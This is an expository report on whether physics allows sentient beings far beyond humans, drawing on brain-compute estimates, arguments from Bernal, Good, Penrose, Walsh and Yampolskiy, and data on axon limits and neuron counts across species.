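# Whether physics permits sentient beings far beyond humans, and what they could be like

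## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Whether physics permits sentient beings far beyond humans is a question for both physics and the philosophy of mind. A human mind depends on a brain of roughly 1.3 kilograms, made of ordinary atoms that obey the same laws as the atoms in a stone or a computer chip. No known law makes this arrangement of atoms the best one for thinking or feeling. Other arrangements might think faster, remember more or feel more than any human does, but showing this requires further argument.

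### Four questions

People who discuss such beings often treat four questions as one. Do the laws of nature allow the being? Could anyone build it? Would it have experience? Is it likely to exist?

A being is physically possible if no law of physics excludes it, whether or not anyone could ever make one. For example, relativity excludes a planet-sized mind in which each half instantly registers what is happening in the other, because no signal travels faster than light. It doesn't exclude a planet-sized mind that works with a delay between its halves. Such a mind might be slow, or need more resources than anyone could gather, but neither would make it physically impossible.

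A being is achievable if it is physically possible and some sequence of steps leads to it from what exists now. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how large the gap between possible and achievable can be. Physics allows a system that behaves like this worm, because the worms exist. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Yet nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions, according to Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

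Experience is separate from both. Carlsmith counts a system as matching the brain at a task if it turns the same kind of input into the same kind of output. One of his example tasks is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as an average reviewer's. He deliberately leaves consciousness out of the definition. A machine could write the same review whether it enjoyed the paper, found it dull, or experienced nothing at all.

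*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives different answers to several of these questions. It treats a machine far more intelligent than humans as possible in principle, beyond the reach of present semiconductor technology, and highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Much more energy-efficient hardware would change that forecast without any change in the laws of physics. Likelihood also depends on matters outside engineering, such as whether anyone wants to build such a being, or whether evolution on another planet has already produced one.

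### Minds, bits and operations

Intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many situations. Sentience means the capacity for experience, including feeling good or bad. Adult humans have both, but more of one does not necessarily bring more of the other. A newborn baby can feel pain long before it can solve a puzzle, and a system might be intelligent without being sentient.

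The substrate of a mind is the material it runs on, such as neurons in an animal or perhaps silicon in a machine. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on its material, so they expect that a mind could run on more than one substrate.

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Two bits distinguish four possibilities, three distinguish eight, and *n* distinguish 2ⁿ. The unit applies to brains as well as machines. Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses, and the strength of a synapse can store some of what the brain has learned. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths.

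An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Computer engineers often count in a larger unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. One FLOP contains many elementary steps. Carlsmith estimates that a standard digital circuit erases about 500 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. A physicist counting bit flips and an engineer counting FLOPs can therefore give figures hundreds of times apart for the same machine.

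### What "more advanced" could mean

One mind can exceed another on at least six scales. Speed is how much thinking a mind does per second of clock time. Memory is the number of bits it can store and retrieve. Size can mean mass, volume or the number of working parts, and duration is how long the mind lasts. These four have units, so a physicist can try to put limits on them. The other two scales are the kinds of problem a mind can solve and the range of experience open to it, including its senses and feelings. Neither has an agreed unit, and a calculation of physical limits bears on them only through a further argument about what speed or memory would make possible.

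A high place on one scale guarantees little on the others. A giant tortoise can outlive a human, and many birds see ultraviolet light that humans cannot, but neither animal can follow a proof. Whether a brain or a computer chip is more advanced also depends on the scale. Carlsmith compares the brain with the V100, a graphics processor of the late 2010s. By his rough figures, which he had not checked, the chip moves data about ten times as fast as the brain over short distances and about 300 times as fast over long ones. But the chip uses 300 watts, compared with the brain's 20, and if each synapse stores about one byte (eight bits), it would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips to match the memory of one brain.

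The best-known classification of superhuman minds is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms. One is speed superintelligence, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry of that name defines as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The definition doesn't require it to reason better than a typical human. At a million times human speed, it would do a century of thinking in about 53 minutes. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that it might partly cope by being very tiny or virtual.

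A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo require the whole to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Its builders could improve it by adding members or by organising them better. It does best on work that divides into independent parts. A million people can search an archive in an afternoon, but their numbers help much less with a proof in which each step depends on the one before it. It is also unclear whether a collective counts as one being, which matters because this report is about beings.

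Bostrom's remaining form, quality superintelligence, is the hardest to define. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Such a system could do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, but it need not be faster at the tasks they can do. A speed superintelligence could therefore outperform it at any task humans can already do, yet never finish some of the tasks it can complete.

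All three are forms of intelligence. None of the definitions requires the system to feel anything or to last for long, so a proof that physics allows all three would not settle whether such systems could be sentient.

### The human yardstick

"Far beyond humans" also needs human figures to start from, and some of the familiar ones are less firm than they look. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review from 2024, gives the standard count of 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the total to a study of just four men's brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the population mean is

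86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4,

or about 73 to 99 billion, where 3.182 is the critical value of the *t*-distribution for four data points. The only other count of the whole brain that he found used the same technique on five elderly women. It gave a mean of 67.3 billion and an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers sex, age, brain weight and laboratory error, and finds no clear explanation for the gap.

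We can't safely judge a mind's capacity by its brain's mass either. Among the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest, though five brains are too few to establish a rule.

Estimates of the brain's power use also vary. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) gives about 20 watts for a 1,350-gram brain, which makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses 20 to 25% of its energy. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) gives 15 watts, and the 2023 paper on energy and superintelligence gives 12.

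| Quantity | Human value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | about 1,350 g | *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* |
| Neurons | 86 billion as usually stated; 61–99 billion on the data | *The uniqueness of the human brain*; Goriely |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | Carlsmith |
| Power | 12–20 W | *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*; *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* |
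| Firing rate of a neuron | 0.1–1 per second on average; peaks above 100 | Carlsmith |
| Signal speed along a nerve fibre | at most about 120 m/s | Bostrom (2014) |
| Computing power sufficient to match the brain | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Carlsmith |

The last row needs the most explanation. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the traffic:

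10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second = 10¹³–10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

He then allows between 1 and 100 FLOPs for each spike that reaches a synapse, which gives 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low figure assumes that a spike simply raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which takes a single addition. The high figure also covers the way this effect builds and fades over some milliseconds, with a margin for other complications. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes between 100 FLOP/s per neuron for simple models and 1,000,000 for detailed ones, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. Learning adds a similar amount at most. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as slow-acting chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to make little difference.

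The estimate depends heavily on the firing rate. Several earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which Carlsmith thinks is far too high, largely because spikes use energy. According to a calculation he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the average were nevertheless 10 spikes per second, the top of his range would rise tenfold.

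His other methods give partial support. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina performs about 10⁹ calculations per second, which scales to 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Artificial neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells need far more computation, and the same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, because the networks may be much larger than the job requires. Another argument uses the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. He thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than that, but he does not call it a strict bound, because nobody has shown that every useful step in the brain erases a bit.

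Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These are personal degrees of confidence. He is a philosopher by training, the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and he reports no consensus among neuroscientists. Other estimates are higher. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an estimate of at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the synapses alone, and warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on how much of its chemistry the program has to copy.

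Even a perfect version of this estimate would show only how much computing power is enough to do the brain's work. A mind of another design might do the same work with much less. Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge like that one but says little about how few a better engineer would need. Having enough computing power is also not the same as having a mind. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, already ran at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range, but it still lacked software that could use that power to do what a brain does.

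## The argument that matter could form minds beyond ours

Nobody has observed a mind far beyond the human level, so the case that physics permits one rests on the argument that if ordinary matter can form a human brain, it could also form something better. Versions of this argument go back almost a century.

### From Bernal to Tegmark

*The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), by the physicist J. D. Bernal, describes surgeons moving a living human brain into a rigid cylinder, with machines to supply its blood and new sense organs for radio waves and X-rays. Nerve impulses are electrical, so Bernal thought surgeons could also connect several brains, by wire or by radio, until they worked as one mind. That mind could outlive its members, because new brains would replace those that died and the group would already share the dead members' memories. Later, synthetic parts would replace individual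 brain cells, and the brain would spread out over a large space. Bernal thought this would not interrupt consciousness, but gave no argument. He called the surgical part of his account a fable, yet gave the whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

The novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon (1937), in *Star Maker*, took some ideas about artificial planets from Bernal's book and described far larger minds. In the novel, rings of artificial worlds surround the stars, and all the worlds around one star can form a single conscious individual. In one small part of the galaxy, thousands of worlds begin to wake as one mind. The stars are also conscious, and layers of glowing gas serve as their sense organs and brain. Telepathy links the parts of the larger minds, and distance has no effect on it. If that means the telepathy is instantaneous, relativity rules out these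 minds as Stapledon describes them.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good applied the argument to computers. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought a computer's parts would probably pulse about a million times as fast as the brain's, but that the machine would still need to do a very large number of things at once. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also assumed that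 there would be a better design for each machine to find, which is part of what the argument has to prove.

The best-known modern statement of the argument is in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They claimed that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute in more advanced ways than human brains do. This leaves open whether such an arrangement would feel anything. In the same sentence, they also claimed that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which goes too far, since the speed of light is one such limit.

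In *Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark accepts that the laws of physics set ultimate limits, and describes any new life-form that future beings might create as "simply elementary particles arranged in some particular way". In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Why AI Will Help Humanity Flourish*, he similarly describes intelligence as information processing by moving particles, and adds that no law of physics rules out machines more intelligent than humans in every respect.

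### The argument in steps

Put as numbered premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Arrangements of particles produce human minds.
2. No known law singles out the brain's arrangement as the best one possible.
3. Evolution, which produced the brain, did not search all possible arrangements.
4. So physics permits arrangements that produce greater minds.

The three premises can at most make the conclusion likely, because all of them could be true and the brain could still, by luck, be the best possible arrangement of matter. How likely the conclusion is depends on how much each premise establishes.

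The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a brain that worked exactly like a human one but 1% faster would make it true. Minds far beyond ours are possible only if there is a large gap between the human level and the highest level that physics allows, and none of the premises is about the size of that gap.

### What human minds prove

Human minds exist, so physics must allow matter to produce human-level intelligence and sentience, but their existence doesn't show whether higher levels are possible. Similarly, birds showed that an animal heavier than air can fly, but not whether anything could fly faster than sound.

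The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, compared minds with muscles to argue that intelligence could go beyond the human level. He pointed to intelligence tests in which nobody scored above 200, and concluded that human intellect is as limited as human strength. But engines had already given people far more power than their muscles could. A workman who could supply about a tenth of a horsepower himself might control a thousand, or 10,000 times as much. Ashby estimated that a machine that amplified intelligence by the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

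IQ can't show that thought has a ceiling, and it can't describe a mind far beyond ours. The scale ranks people against one another, with an average of 100 and, on the usual modern version, a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 70 billion would score above 200. The absence of such people therefore reflects the scale and the size of the population, not a limit on thought. An IQ of a million is meaningless because no one could hold that rank in any population.

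Ashby argued that a machine can be more intelligent than its designer. Many people have thought this impossible because a machine can only do what its designer built it to do. Ashby treated intelligence as the ability to select the right answer from many possible ones, and measured selection in bits. Suppose you choose one of two plumbers, and your secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in a directory. Your selection took one bit, and your secretary's took log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can make a small selection that sets off a much larger one. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, searched a random collection of about 300,000 internal settings until four needles came to rest at their central positions, and he had not worked out beforehand which settings would do this.

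This removes one supposed prohibition, but a blind search soon becomes hopeless. One of Ashby's examples is an equation of 13 symbols, each of which could be any of 50. That allows 50¹³, or about 10²², strings. A machine that tested a billion per second would take almost 400,000 years to test them all. A greater mind would need a much better way of searching, and Ashby's argument doesn't show that one exists for every hard problem.

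### A missing prohibition

On one reading, the second premise means that no law of physics refers to brains or ranks them above other arrangements. This is certainly true, but it proves little, because a maximum usually follows from several general principles together, none of which refers to it. For example, no axiom of geometry refers to the pyramids in which greengrocers stack oranges, yet in 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement packs equal spheres more densely.

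The premise may instead mean that the laws of physics, taken together, allow something better than the brain. This restates the conclusion, so anyone who shifts to it from the more modest meaning assumes what they set out to prove.

The phrase "no known law forbids it" has a similar problem, because physicists can say this of anything too vague to check. A "greater mind" has no stated mass, number of parts or power supply, so nobody can calculate whether it would overheat or fall apart. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett criticises Tegmark on these grounds, complaining that Tegmark argues in broad terms that superintelligence is likely but passes over the engineering difficulties of building it. Part of this complaint concerns only what is achievable, but without a design, nobody can tell whether a difficulty is practical or comes from the laws of physics.

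### How evolution searched

The argument depends more on the third premise. It is easy to show that evolution tried very few of the available options. A human genome is a string of about three billion chemical letters, each of which can be one of four. The number of possible strings of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Even if bacteria of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms each had made up the whole mass of the Earth and reproduced every 20 minutes for four billion years, fewer than 10⁵⁴ would have lived, a number with at most 54 digits.

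But this calculation shows less than it seems to, because a search can find the best option without trying them all, just as someone can reach the top of a smooth, single-peaked hill by always walking upwards. The argument depends on whether evolution could have become stuck on a lower hill.

Bernal argued that natural processes cannot start afresh when a new need arises and can only modify existing structures. His example was the swim bladder of fish, which he thought had turned into the lung. Biologists now believe that the lung turned into the swim bladder, which illustrates his point equally well. Each intermediate animal also has to survive and reproduce. Evolution therefore can't take a brain apart and rebuild it on a different plan, even if the new plan would be much better.

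The materials available to evolution also limit the minds it can produce. Bernal expected that people would have a thousand materials for making living things, where nature had only one. Natural selection is a further limit because it favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, so a cleverer brain that used too much food or took too long to mature could lose out to a duller one.

These facts make it unlikely that the human brain is the best possible arrangement of matter, but they don't show how far it falls short. A search with poor methods and the wrong goal can still come close to the maximum if the maximum is low, so estimating the shortfall requires evidence about brains themselves.

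### How high the ceiling might be

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that physics limits any thinking machine, and he suspects that intelligence may have further limits that emerge from its complexity. He sees no reason to suppose either that humans are at or close to the limit or that the limit is far above us. In 2016 he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but he disputed the claim that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

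His example of an emergent limit is Dunbar's number, the estimate that humans can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. This is a poor example for his purpose because the number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size across primates, which suggests that a species with a larger brain could maintain more relationships. Dunbar's number would then be a limit on one kind of brain, and it isn't evidence of a limit on all minds.

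In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that physical limits on intelligence certainly exist, but may lie so far above anything we could reach that they would make no practical difference. This is a fair answer to the claim that the limits are low, but Walsh claims only that we have no reason to think they are high, and Yampolskiy's reply doesn't give one. Yampolskiy also suggests that the constants of physics might change, perhaps faster than intelligence could improve. No experiment has established that any fundamental constant changes, and if one did, the change could lower the limits as easily as raise them.

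The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh imagines a system that improves itself repeatedly, with each gain half the size of the last. If it starts at 1 and first gains ½, its total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2,

so it never gets beyond twice its original level. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, in which the gains also shrink but the total has no upper bound:

1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … = ∞.

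The mathematics is right, but this total grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. Nobody knows whether gains in intelligence would follow either series, or whether a single number could measure them.

The best possible performance on some tasks is known exactly. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers in an earlier paper, which he quotes in his reply. Researchers have worked out perfect play for that game, so no mind could do better. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. One example is determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Walsh points out that more computing power would not change this. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve such problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He seems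 right, since humans have no known method for solving undecidable problems either, so they don't set a limit at the human level in particular.

Neither writer gives a reason to place the general ceiling just above us or far above us. Walsh concedes that the physical limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than the biological and chemical limits on our brains. If so, the hardware has room to improve, though he would add that better hardware need not improve thinking by the same amount.

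### Dualism

Dualists reject the first premise because they hold that the mind, or at least conscious experience, is more than the physical workings of the brain. If a mind needs a soul that no arrangement of particles can supply, a better arrangement might produce an intelligent machine but not a mind.

Not all dualists draw that conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that consciousness can't be reduced to physical processes, but according to Mind Matters' *Chalmers and Penrose Clash Over “Conscious Computers”* (2022), he thinks computers could be conscious. On a view like his, experience is an extra feature of the world that could accompany a silicon system as well as a brain.

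The argument also works with a weaker first premise. Anaesthetics remove consciousness and brain injuries can change memory and character, so even a dualist has to accept that a person's mental life depends heavily on the state of the brain. If different arrangements of matter go with different minds, we can still ask whether some arrangement would go with a mind greater than ours. A dualist who says no would need to explain why the link between matter and mind stops at the human level.

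Dualism also bears more on sentience than on intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) note that a machine doesn't have to be conscious to change the world according to its preferences, and give chess programs as a simple example. A dualist who denied that machines could feel would still need a separate argument that unfeeling matter couldn't solve problems better than we do.

### Penrose and non-computable physics

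The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that minds depend on physics but raises a different objection, denying that a computer could do everything a mind does. In *Emperor's new mind*, a summary of his book of that name, Penrose (1990) asks whether the laws of physics are computable, meaning that an algorithm could work out their consequences. He came to believe that the brain uses physical processes for which no algorithm exists.

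His main evidence comes from mathematics. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two separate arguments in Penrose's later book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), both based on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. The basic idea takes four steps:

1. Take any set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could use to prove statements of arithmetic.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, which is true exactly when F cannot prove it.
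3. If F is consistent, F cannot prove G, so G is true.
4. A mathematician who knows that F is consistent can therefore see that G is true, although a computer limited to F can never prove it.

Penrose concludes that no such F can capture everything that mathematicians do. The London Review of Books' review of *Shadows of the Mind* replies that when we see a truth that one algorithm misses, this shows only that we aren't using that algorithm, and we might be using another. The fourth step also requires the mathematician to know that F is consistent. If F were a complete description of her reasoning, it might be far too complicated for her to check.

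Penrose still needs a physical process in the brain that no computer can imitate. According to a review in the mathematics magazine Plus, he proposed that quantum behaviour, coordinated over a large scale, controls the connections between nerve cells. Standard quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one but cannot solve uncomputable ones. Penrose therefore relies on physics that nobody has yet discovered. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, sums up Penrose's position as the claim that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics.

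If he is right about all of this, any machine that only carries out algorithms lacks some human ability, however fast it runs. Emulations of the brain would then fail, and the claim that every greater mind would be a computer would be false.

But matter can be arranged in ways other than computers, and if Penrose is right, the brain is one of them. His argument doesn't imply that the brain makes the best possible use of the new physics. A larger organ built on the same principle, or a device that used the same process in another material, might do more. In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose himself says that if we knew how to harness the relevant physics, we could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device that was non-human and perhaps not even biological. He denies only that we could do it by computing.

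Heck and Rapaport (2013) point out that a physical brain need not be a computer, so an argument that minds can outdo computers doesn't show that minds are non-physical. Heck thinks that arguments that minds can outdo computers are no good anyway. Rapaport adds that two physical things need not have the same abilities, since his pencil is physical but can't do what his brain does. By the same reasoning, the fact that brains and other arrangements of matter consist of the same particles doesn't guarantee that any of the others can do more than a brain.

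### Two ways to close the gap

The argument is stronger if particular constraints hold the brain back and another arrangement could escape them. For instance, signals travel far more slowly along nerve fibres than in a wire, where they can reach a large fraction of the speed of light. This difference supports the argument only if faster signals would improve the thinking of the whole system without creating a worse problem, such as more heat than the system could get rid of. If so, the brain isn't the best arrangement, even if nobody has a complete design for a better one.

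The other way is to describe a greater mind explicitly, giving its size, its parts, its energy supply and the way its parts communicate in enough detail for a physicist to check each against the known laws. The description also has to include how the parts work together to think, since computing power alone doesn't make a mind. Nobody has to know how to build such a mind. The physicist David Deutsch makes the separate claim that people could build anything the laws permit if they had the right knowledge.

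## How close the human brain is to its own limits

Most of the evidence that particular constraints limit the brain comes from its axons, the fibres that carry spikes. The human brain contains more than 100,000 kilometres of these fibres, according to Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*. Making this network faster or larger usually makes something else worse.

### Fast wires and thin wires

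A thicker axon carries signals faster but takes up more space and uses more energy. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 review by the journalist Douglas Fox, reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to arrive as quickly as before. By this rule, its axons would need to be four times as wide. Each axon would then fill 2 × 4² = 32 times its original volume, in a brain with only eight times the volume. Axons with a fatty insulation called myelin do better, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width, but a larger brain also needs more myelinated axons.

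In practice, signals take longer to cross larger brains. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* notes that axons don't seem to thicken in proportion to brain size. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. This may not be entirely a disadvantage, since *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that slow axons could have their own uses.

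A brain could instead save space by using thinner axons, but these are noisy. An axon produces a spike by opening ion channels, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through its membrane. Heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. In a very thin axon, a single accidental opening can start a false spike, whereas a wide axon needs many channels to open together. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open.

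*Axon size matters* describes a mathematical model by Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin in which false spikes increase exponentially as the axon gets thinner. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes their critical diameters: 0.15 micrometres for a common type of mammalian neuron and 0.2 for a squid. Two such different animals have similar limits, which suggests that small changes to the ion channels wouldn't help much. Laughlin told Scientific American that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes per second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. These simulation results suggest that some of our axons are very near the limit.

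Shrinking the rest of the neuron causes similar trouble. In simulations from *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 2 micrometres across fired about 30 false spikes per second. They also had too little room for mitochondria, which would have to power those spikes.

### Why growth stops helping

If every one of *U* processing units has its own fibre to every other, the number of fibres is

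*C* = *U*(*U* − 1).

Connecting every unit directly to every other takes 999,000 fibres for a thousand units and almost four million for two thousand. Brains avoid this by connecting most neurons locally and only some over long distances. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others. A signal can therefore reach up to a million modules through one intermediary, which covers almost the whole cortex.

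Even so, the wiring grows faster than the brain. Hofman compared the brains of monkeys, apes and humans, and found that when brain volume doubles, the cortex's grey matter (its cell bodies and local connections) also roughly doubles, but its white matter (long-range axons) grows by a factor of about 2.4. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. It would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cm³. The other parts, such as the brainstem and cerebellum, have to fit into what is left:

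subcortical volume = brain volume − cortical grey matter − white matter.

In Hofman's model, this remainder peaks at 366 cm³ in a brain of about 3,500 cm³ and falls to zero at about 8,750 cm³. He takes the peak to mark the maximum processing capacity of a brain of our design. On this measure, the human brain, at about 1,400 cm³, has roughly two-thirds of the maximum capacity.

The weak step is inferring capacity from volume, because nobody has shown that a primate's ability to think increases with the volume of its subcortical regions. The remainder is also sensitive to error, because at its peak it is only about 10% of the brain. A 5% error in the predicted size of the cortex would change it by about 44%. The model also extrapolates to a brain 2.5 times the size of the largest in the data.

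Hofman cites two other calculations that give similar sizes. Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled processing per second as a function of connectivity and signal speed. They calculated that the human brain processes 20–30% less than an optimal brain, which would have about twice its volume and so process about 25–43% more. John Prothero and John Sundsten studied the folds of the cortex. Folding fits a large sheet into a small skull and keeps its connections short, but the axons of each fold have to pass through a gap at its base. They calculated that the total area of these gaps would be greatest in a brain of 2,800 cm³. All three calculations assume the brain's present design, and Hofman accepts that new structures could evolve.

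Hofman doubts that food, heat or birth sets the limit. Blood carries heat away from the brain, so a larger heart and faster blood flow could cool and feed a larger brain. Cochrane's group calculated that heat and energy supply would not restrict the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. Much of the brain's growth happens after birth, so Hofman thinks an adult brain could be larger without any great change in the brain of a newborn, though childhood could be longer as a result.

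### Neurons counted across species

Brain size alone does not determine intelligence, since elephants and whales have larger brains than humans but are not smarter. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain does, so a heavier brain holds fewer per gram, but primate neurons grow very little. According to Fox's review in Scientific American, a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain of 45 kilograms.

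The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has tested this by counting brain cells. Her method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into a uniform liquid of cell nuclei, so a few drops represent the whole. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) applied it to one African elephant. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) counted the cells in half of one whale's brain and doubled the result.

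| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,350 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan | — | — | about 8 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in its cerebellum, at the back of the brain, possibly to control the trunk or process very low-pitched sounds. Its cortex has twice the mass of ours but a third of the neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex explains human ability better than brain size does. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed counting the neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, which would have put the elephant far ahead of us.

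Researchers dispute the whale neuron counts. Stereology, an older method, counts cells in a sample of thin slices and scales up the result. It gave the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new figure. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used the same method in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) and found more neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale than in that of any other mammal studied, including humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give that count as over 37 billion and suspect that it rests on too few samples. Their own figure of about 3 billion is a prediction based on the pilot whale's relatives on land. If the higher figure is right, the number of cortical neurons doesn't explain why humans are more intelligent.

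Parrots and songbirds pack about twice as many neurons into their brains as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird brains* suggests that birds evolved small, densely packed neurons because they had to stay light enough to fly, and that these neurons may also communicate faster. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens match apes on both kinds of test, though their brains are far smaller.

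Correcting for body size only partly improves brain size as a guide to intelligence. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body. Humans score about 7.5, but capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, which are more flexible thinkers, and the African elephant scores about the same as a squirrel. Among people, *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026) gives a correlation of about 0.4 between intelligence and the volume inside the skull, so volume statistically accounts for only about 16% of the variation in intelligence.

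Neuron counts are also disputed as a measure of ability. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) points out that neuron numbers in birds and mammals increase with body mass, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean exceptional ability. Some fish and reptiles match birds and mammals on particular tasks despite having far fewer neurons. A count also leaves out how the neurons connect.

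### Which constraints a designed brain would escape

Some of the limits come from human ancestry. A human brain has to fit through a pelvis suited to walking upright, run on the food a person can find, and grow from an embryo. Its layout also follows the primate plan behind Hofman's curves. A brain of living neurons in a vat, with pumps for its blood, would not be limited by the pelvis or the food supply. If its builders could arrange the neurons freely, it might not be limited by Hofman's curves either.

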